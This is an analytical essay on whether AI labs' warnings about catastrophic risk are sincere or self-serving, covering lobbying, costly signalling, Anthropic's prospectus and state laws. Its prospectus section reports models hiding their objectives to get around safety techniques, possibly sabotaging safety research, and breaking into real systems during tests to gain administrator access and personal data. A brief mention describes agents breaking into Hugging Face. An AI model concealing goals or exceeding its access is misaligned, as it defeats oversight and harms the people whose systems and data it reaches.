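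*When AI builds itself* is a warning that also works as publicity for Anthropic's products. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a standard exercise in making training code run faster, its models went from about a 3-fold speedup to about 52-fold in a year. These results are evidence that AI may soon build its own successors, but they also give customers a reason to buy a subscription. However, Anthropic included caveats that advertisers usually leave out. It said that its headline figure, eight times as much code per engineer, was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, and that the 52-fold result should not be read as a real-world training speedup.

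Other companies noticed that the danger was good for business. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, several took advantage of the sudden interest in recursive self-improvement, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after it.

Investors are divided. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P told Axios that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people fear that doom talk will backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries much more about an ordinary operational or security failure.

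There is very little research on whether warnings raise a lab's value, and the closest studies measure something else. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) looked for days on which the shares of major American AI companies moved together for industry-specific reasons. The events behind those moves were acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. Warnings were not among them, though OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shares to study. Alarming material about AI can move markets, as Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* reported in February 2026, but the shares that moved were those of companies that AI was supposed to hurt. DoorDash, Uber, Mastercard and American Express each fell by at least 4% after a widely read doomsday memo mentioned them.

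*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a theoretical paper with analysis and prose produced by AI agents, suggests that a warning's effect on AI share prices depends on the danger it describes. Investors who fear losing their livelihoods to AI can buy AI shares as partial insurance, because the shares would pay out if that happened. In the model, a 1% probability of such an upheaval roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. The prospect of extinction has the opposite effect, because nobody would be left to collect. If the model is right, a lab that wanted to raise its share price would do better to warn of unemployment than of extinction.

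Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk spread, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

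Frightening people about AI can also put executives in danger. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described a criminal complaint against a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatening to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman afterwards asked the public to discuss AI more calmly.

The advertising explanation is quite convincing for warnings about cybersecurity, because the company is selling the same ability that frightens people, but it is a poor explanation for warnings that the company's future products may kill its customers.

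### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

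Safety laws can favour large companies over small ones, as regulation has in other industries. Suppose that complying with a law costs $10 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The large company might welcome the law because it gains more from having fewer competitors than it loses by complying. Developers who publish their models' weights face a further problem, since they can't filter or monitor a model that other people run on their own machines.

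Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei published a long rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic, so his praise is not independent evidence.

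The laws themselves are a better answer to the claim that safety rules favour big technology companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois' new audit requirement applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The imaginary $10 million bill would come to 2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a start-up would pay nothing. Much of the established industry also fought these rules. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had raised over $125 million by February 2026. The fund used some of the money to attack Bores, a New York assemblymember, partly because he had co-sponsored the state's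 AI safety law.

This doesn't rule out a subtler version of the capture argument. A lab that already does most of the testing a law demands would pay less to comply than a rival of the same size that doesn't, so Anthropic could gain an advantage over OpenAI or Google without harming any start-ups. But a company that sincerely believed in its own safety practices would want the same law. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, makes a related charge against OpenAI, which endorsed four state bills in September while asking for national rules that exempt start-ups and open-weight models. Nair thinks the result would favour incumbents. It might, if they get to write the standard, but a company trying to crush small rivals probably wouldn't ask for them to be exempt.

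The strategy works only if fear produces support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports survey results consistent with this. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support restricting it, while people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that a lab's warnings could undercut the strategy, because people who become afraid of AI may also come to trust the lab for being honest about the risk.

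A lab also cannot control which rules others use its warnings to justify. When Altman complained that nobody was listening to him, Gounardes and Bores (2025) used his words in *Sam Altman is Right* to promote the New York bill they were sponsoring.

### What the labs lobbied for

Bores has made the sharpest charge of hypocrisy. In September 2026, as AI leaders were calling for restraint, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Axios reported that he was referring to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores is not neutral, given who was paying for advertisements against him, but anyone can compare the companies' lobbying records with their warnings.

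| Proposal | Main effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Consulted on the text | Consulted on the text |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | Shield from liability for catastrophes | Backed it, later disowned the shield | Opposed it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit of whether a lab follows its own safety framework | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
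| Massachusetts, Senate provision | Outside evaluation of models' dangers every 120 days | Opposes it | Supports it |

Bores consulted the large AI companies while drafting New York's RAISE Act. According to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, he said that those talks led to the removal of third-party audits, which the industry refused to accept. He named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies he consulted, so Anthropic may have been less supportive of audits than its later positions suggest.

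The Illinois liability bill is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that SB 3444 would have protected a developer from liability if its model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The protection would have extended to cases involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill gave nobody the means to enforce it. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another that combined incident reporting with child safety rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped draft liability bills elsewhere, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

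In April an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while keeping the technology available. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, later said that the blanket support had been an oversight and that the company never supported the liability shield. Such an oversight is hard to explain, because the shield was the bill's main purpose.

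OpenAI then supported SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted in July. Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he was pleasantly surprised. Three trade groups opposed the bill, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not exist yet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called that argument weak because the audits don't begin until 2028. It warned instead that the auditor checks only whether a lab keeps its own promises, and that some labs' promises are too vague to check. For example, a lab that says it "may" consult outside experts complies even if it consults none.

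The Massachusetts provision would close that gap. Independent evaluators would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the provision defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. They would publish their findings, though the state could not use them to halt development. Ryan (2026), *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers lawmakers fear, and that differing state rules would cause confusion.

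The worry about delay is reasonable, since four months is a short cycle for a serious evaluation. But in September OpenAI's chief scientist warned that labs could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and a company that believes this should want outside evaluation. When Axios reported Bores's charge alongside the company's position, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said he wanted a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, but neither statement covered outside evaluation.

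Bores is right that OpenAI lobbies for less regulation than its warnings imply is needed, but "the very opposite" is too strong for a company that endorsed the country's first mandatory audits. The record also weakens the capture theory in OpenAI's case, because the company has mostly used its influence to make rules lighter and more uniform. Anthropic's lobbying matches its warnings better. Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the company's employees gave that much to candidates and committees in the state while the provision was pending, far less than the $125 million on the other side. The provision may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) noted in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version of the bill lacks it and that both chambers must agree by January 5.

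### Attention to present harms

Other critics think the warnings draw attention to the wrong dangers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told The Star that "the real danger is not in the future" but in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion tactic by people heavily invested in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, similarly said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

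Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into steps and found most of them poorly supported. Talk of extinction supposedly brings hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, shifts those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. Each of these would then leave less attention for present harms. But tobacco and energy executives dominated their policy debates by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and power. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

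The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. They then rated how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

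Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines may have distracted readers from immediate harms, whose impact they rated 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

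That is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can only worry about one thing at a time. It is much weaker evidence about the people who set priorities. A legislature has limited hours and a foundation has a limited budget, and five headlines on a survey site can't show how either would divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, expresses the same reservation and still describes the question as contested. Whittaker's complaint is mainly about institutions, so the experiments don't refute it, but to support it she would need evidence that some institution had neglected a present harm because of a warning about a future one.

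### Recruitment and excuses

A lab that takes the danger seriously should find it easier to hire people who do too. These are often the researchers it most needs, and some would refuse to work for a company that dismissed their fears. The idea that labs issue warnings to help with hiring has few prominent advocates, and little evidence beyond Amodei's account of candidates who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Recruiting this way also has a drawback for the company, because employees who came for the warnings expect it to act on them. After Coxon's resignation in September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Such statements from staff just before an IPO could put off investors.

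The other suspicion is that labs issue warnings to defend themselves against later blame. The Next Web suggested that policy papers may serve as "reputational insurance", allowing a company to say it warned everyone without having to slow down. American public companies similarly list the risks to their business at length in their annual reports, partly so they can show investors they disclosed a problem before it happened.

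In court, a warning can do the company as much harm as good. It shows that executives knew of the danger, and knowingly ignoring a danger is roughly what lawyers mean by recklessness. Even under SB 3444's generous liability shield, a victim's lawyers could have quoted the developer's own essays to argue that the shield did not apply. A company mainly interested in escaping blame would do better to say little and lobby for immunity, so OpenAI's early support for the bill is stronger evidence of blame-shifting than anything it has published about superintelligence.

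### When a useful warning is true

The danger could be real even if all of these explanations are correct. A company that sells flood barriers profits from telling a town that the river is rising, but the river may still be rising. The motive does give people less reason to rely on the company's word. If a lab would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning by itself is no evidence, and people have to judge the danger from other sources. One is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Another is an actual incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

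Anyone who discounts the labs' warnings because the labs have an interest in them has the same reason to discount their critics' claims. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Altman was talking about a competitor's product, and the trade groups that called audits premature represent companies that might have to pay for them. The critics' arguments may still be good, and so may the labs'.

A company with thousands of employees is unlikely to have a single motive. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist warned about the pace of development, its lobbyists tried to stop outside evaluations in Massachusetts, and a political fund backed by one of its founders paid for attacks on a lawmaker who wanted more oversight. All of them may have meant what they said. The result can still suit the company, because managers can choose which sincere opinions to publish, which to turn into lobbying positions and which to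 leave in internal discussions. A personal post like Hubinger's probably hasn't been through that selection, so it is better evidence than an official essay of what people inside the labs believe.

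## How to tell a sincere warning from a useful one

A lab that believes in a danger and a lab that only profits from talking about it can publish the same essay, but they are less likely to behave the same way when acting on the belief requires a sacrifice. Economists call statements cheap talk when speakers give up nothing to make them and aren't bound by them. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because it would require a large sacrifice from someone who didn't hold that belief.

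The American economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He showed that employers could reasonably pay graduates more even if college had taught them nothing useful, because a degree is evidence of ability as long as less able people find it harder to earn. Expense alone doesn't show that a warning is sincere, because a cynical lab would also spend millions on an AI safety campaign if it brought in more than that from new customers.

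Suppose a lab loses c by taking some action and gains b in publicity, easier hiring and goodwill. A sincere lab, which believes in the danger, also gains v, the value it places on making a disaster less likely. A cynical lab acts only if b is greater than c, while a sincere lab acts if b + v is greater than c. The action therefore distinguishes them when b < c < b + v. If b is 2 and v is 4, both labs will act when c is 1, only the sincere lab will act when c is 5, and neither will act when c is 7. So a lab that refuses a very large sacrifice may still be sincere. Public praise makes the action weaker evidence of sincerity, because it raises b and gives cynical labs more reason to act.

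### The inference with numbers

Some sincere labs make no sacrifices and some insincere ones make them for other reasons, so an observer can only estimate how likely a lab is to be sincere. In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, half are sincere. If 90% of the sincere labs and 80% of the insincere ones would warn of catastrophic risk when doing so requires no sacrifice, 170 labs give the warning, and 90 of those (53%) are sincere. If 50% of the sincere labs and 10% of the insincere ones would make some sacrifice, 60 labs make it, and 50 of those (83%) are sincere.

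| | Sincere labs that do it | Insincere labs that do it | Chance of sincerity if a lab does it | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free statement | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly act | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Only the ratio of the first two percentages in each row matters, and it is 1.125 for the statement and 5 for the costly act. An observer multiplies the starting odds by that ratio. Someone who starts with a 10% chance that a lab is sincere (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 11% after the statement and 36% after the costly act. A firm sceptic can therefore reasonably remain sceptical even after a lab makes a real sacrifice.

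Several pieces of evidence multiply the odds in the same way, but only if they are independent. Ten independent statements that a lab loses nothing by making would raise a probability of 50% to 76%. But a lab that has warned about extinction once loses very little by doing it again, so its essays are far from independent, and ten of them are hardly better evidence than one.

These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and their motives are what the observer is trying to find out. The arithmetic still shows why an observer should ask what a lab gave up by acting and who else would have done the same. It only helps judge whether a lab means what it says, and even a sincere warning can be mistaken.

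### What labs and their staff have given up

How much a company sacrifices by withholding a product depends on what it could have sold. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, it gave up some revenue for the weeks before a planned wide release. A lab that wanted publicity might have done the same, as Altman alleged, and so might one whose lawyers feared a customer's cyberattack. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company has admitted underestimating how much it would need, and a lab that can't serve everyone loses less by turning people away. Keeping Model 2 in-house is even weaker evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic benefits from using it and outsiders can't tell what it would have earned. A lab that held a model back for a year while competitors sold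 something similar would be much more convincing.

Publishing unflattering results embarrasses a lab and gives future plaintiffs material to use against it. The value of this signal depends on whether the result is really unflattering. When a lab reports that its model is dangerously good at biology, customers also learn that the model is good at biology. Anthropic's admission that filters against biological weapons had been off for some 50,000 contractors has no such upside, and is among the hardest of its 2026 disclosures to explain as marketing. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover the lapse, and a company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to fix it quietly.

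Refusing a contract can be expensive too. Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. Few cynical companies would take that risk. But Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the refusal is evidence that it will lose money over a principle, and only indirect evidence that it believes AI could cause extinction.

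Coxon's resignation in September is the clearest case of personal sacrifice, because it meant giving up shares about ten weeks before the public could buy them. Hardly anybody would do that for effect, so it is good evidence of what Coxon believes. Anthropic can't claim credit for it, though, because Coxon was accusing the company of recklessness. We also learn little from it about the colleagues who stayed, because they kept their shares whether they were frightened or not.

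A company that has backed a binding law can't cancel it later, as it could a promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's safety policy, points out that the original 2023 version only implied a pause and let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer thresholds, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades labs' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay stresses that each loosening came at a higher valuation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors valued Anthropic more highly at nearly every stage and a tightening would have come at a higher valuation too. The escape clause is the better argument, because a lab gives up very little by making a promise it can cancel when keeping it becomes expensive.

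Anthropic's support for outside evaluations in Massachusetts passes the test fairly well, because the terms are strict, the bill might fail, and the company would have to live with the results if it passed. Endorsing a mild bill that is certain to pass would be much easier. Some critics think Anthropic's record as a whole looks more like that. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin writes that the company lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that California's governor vetoed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), accuses Anthropic of resisting whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. It also accuses co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. Both pieces come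 from committed opponents of the company. If they are right, though, Anthropic supported regulation most readily when it was weak, as an insincere lab would.

### The prospectus of October 26, 2026

Anthropic made its most formal warning to people considering buying its shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, lists risk factors. If the filing misstates an important fact or misleads readers by leaving one out, buyers who lose money can sue without having to prove that the company lied on purpose. The executives and directors who sign the filing can also be liable.

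The State of AI, a website, argues that this changes how much weight a warning deserves. It says that for five years, talking about existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic and had helped its brand stand out. Sincerity should be harder to fake in a statement made under legal liability.

The length of a company's list of risks is poor evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's list has 69,800 words by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Facebook, now Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages, whereas Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, used 38 of more than 250. But Quantinuum's list has 50,400 words, even though nobody suspects the quantum computers it builds of threatening humanity.

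The best-known passage is a sentence about extinction, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reprints in full. It says that people within Anthropic, other researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

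Other passages, about Anthropic's own situation, are more revealing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it, or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. Anthropic also concedes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

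In the sardonic commentary *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) picks out two further admissions. The first is that a flaw in one model could spread into later ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect. The second is that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own rate of development until after it has happened. The company's safety framework uses such an acceleration as a threshold, so the safeguards tied to that threshold could start too late.

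Anthropic warns in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses, however large) and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Investors can use this information, because it means that in the worst case the losses could fall on the company and then, once its money ran out, on the victims.

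The prospectus also reports that four Anthropic models have already broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collect more credentials and open an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also said that people have circumvented its safeguards, and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to someone developing chemical or biological weapons.

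### Extraordinary or played down?

Most of the press treated the document as astonishing. Mills called its contents "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan used nearly the same words. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was trying to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

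The journalists compared the prospectus with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say. His comparison is more useful for judging sincerity. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and Hubinger put it above 10% within a decade. The sentence in the prospectus has no probability in it, only the statement that people have raised concerns. That is plainly true whatever the managers think, so even a company that regarded the whole idea as nonsense could have signed it, and legal liability adds little to the statement's credibility.

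Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's parody *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) imagined the lawyers writing that there was no guarantee the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The parody was blunter than the actual filing, which did not blame the company's own products.

The passages on research are better evidence, because in them Anthropic makes claims about its own models that could be wrong. They also run against its commercial interest. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic has told investors that the AI it depends on for research may corrupt its next product. Sceptics answer that the passages also advertise how far along Anthropic is. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark accused the labs of warning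 about self-improvement in public while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage", in a post that appears in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

The prospectus is more guarded than Anthropic's chief executive about what the company would do. When trading began on November 19, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as committing Anthropic on its own only to embedded evaluators, with everything else depending on the rest of the industry. For an investor who wants to know what Anthropic would do under pressure, the prospectus is the better guide because lawyers approved it.

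### Why lawyers list everything

A company can be sued for leaving out a risk that later happens, while listing one that never happens only adds a few lines to the filing. Its lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before going public. If 98% of sincere labs and 95% of insincere ones would include a sentence about extinction, finding that sentence would raise the probability that a lab is sincere from 50% to only about 51%.

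Anthropic's lawyers had an extra reason to include the extinction warning in the prospectus. Its executives had been warning about extinction for years, so omitting it would have given plaintiffs an easy case. On this view, the prospectus warning is mostly a consequence of the earlier ones. But Musk has also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and SpaceX went public in June. If Mills is right that no modern company had gone to such existential extremes before Anthropic, SpaceX's lawyers settled for a milder warning. The difference may be because AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, but it suggests that Anthropic had some choice.

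Anthropic has the same incentive to disclose the break-ins. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred, so a careful lawyer would insist on mentioning them. Readers can rely on those disclosures as facts, but can learn little from them about Anthropic's motives.

Earlier warnings may have been riskier for the labs than The State of AI suggests. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the filing lists the company's own candour as a risk, since its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also expects its position on safety to bring "political backlash". A lab that foresaw these consequences was putting its own interests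 at risk when it published its warnings.

The warnings did not stop people from buying. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day up 17%, which valued the company at over $1.3 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion people had once expected (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). The warnings might have caused some of the shortfall by frightening investors. It might equally have come from slower growth in the third quarter or a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia the week before, and nobody has separated these effects. In any case, the strength of the signal depends on what the company expected the warnings to cost when it filed, and Anthropic's managers had already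 seen investors put in large sums after years of warnings.

Anthropic's governance structure is a more promising signal than its list of risks. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. A founder interested only in money would not volunteer for that. But a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Plenty of technology founders keep voting control for ordinary reasons. Still, the arrangement has the same weakness as the old safety policy, because the people who accepted the limits kept a way to escape them.

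### Disclosures the law requires

Chakravorti mainly objects that a prospectus covers only the harm AI could do to shareholders. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills to it. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else.

Two state laws require part of this, though only for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

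| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably deter them more.

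SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including systems like Model 2 that customers never see, but these summaries aren't made public.

Once a law requires a disclosure, the disclosure is almost useless as evidence of motive. Every covered company has to make it, sincere or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that a lab is sincere don't change. A lab that publishes its first safety framework in 2026 may simply be obeying the law, whereas publishing one in 2023 was voluntary. Labs reveal more about their motives through the choices the law still leaves them. SB 53 requires summaries, so Anthropic's detailed account of its biology tests on Mythos 5.1 goes further than it had to. The law also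 lets companies black out trade secrets and security details, as long as they describe what they removed and why. A lab that redacts only attack instructions gives a better impression than one that redacts every number outsiders could use to check it, and Anthropic's removal of many figures on how much AI speeds up its research counts against it here.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This covers labs that exaggerate a danger to impress customers as well as labs that hide one, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Forecasts about superintelligence will nearly always qualify for that exception. Claims about what a particular test found, or whether a filter was running, are much easier to prove wrong, so the law should make those claims more trustworthy, though it doesn't settle whether AI could cause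 extinction.

The California law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Because employees risk less by speaking up under this law, a protected report is weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's resignation was. The public is still better off, because regulators can hear from employees who know something important and can't afford to give up their shares.

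## Whether announcing a dangerous capability makes a lab a target

A warning that convinces the public can also convince a foreign intelligence service. If a lab gives up revenue to hold a model back, its warning is more credible, and a state that wants such a model has more reason to try to get it.

One argument is that announcing a dangerous capability raises the risk that a state will steal the model or pressure the people who made it. States try harder to take things they believe are valuable, and an announcement makes them more confident that the lab has something valuable. On this view, openness gives the lab some protection, but not enough to offset the extra attention.

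Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a state tries to steal a model nobody has announced, and a 25% chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk of theft is then 10%. If an announcement raises the chance of an attempt to 60%, the risk rises to 15% unless the lab also becomes harder to steal from. To keep the risk at 10%, the lab would have to cut the chance of success to about 17%. Whatever the starting figures, if an announcement raises the chance of an attempt by half, the lab has to cut the chance of success by a third to keep the risk the same.

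Most people would agree that states go after valuable things. It is less obvious that states learn much from an announcement, or that openness does little to protect a lab.

### Saying that it exists and saying how it works

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for information whose details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an "idea hazard", the general idea is enough to create the risk, even without the details. For example, merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one.

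He also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an especially potent idea raises the risk even if the idea is already public. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm to find the most effective ones. Experts who talk constantly about defending their country against engineered viruses narrow that search.

A lab that published its weights or training methods would create a data hazard. A lab that only announces that its model can break into most computers creates an idea hazard, because rivals learn that they can aim for the same capability, and an attention hazard, because spies learn which company to watch. Announcing the capability while keeping the method secret may encourage theft more than full secrecy or full disclosure would, because a state has no particular reason to steal a capability it has never heard of or a method it already has. This is a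 poor reason to publish the method, though, since everyone else would have it too.

Bostrom's "knowing-too-much hazard" is the risk that people's knowledge makes them targets. His example is two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife. The Soviet authorities later executed them after a supposedly unrelated trial. A state that wants an AI researcher's help has a different motive, since it needs the researcher alive and working. But in both cases the danger depends on what others think the person knows, and a lab's announcement can change what others think its whole staff knows.

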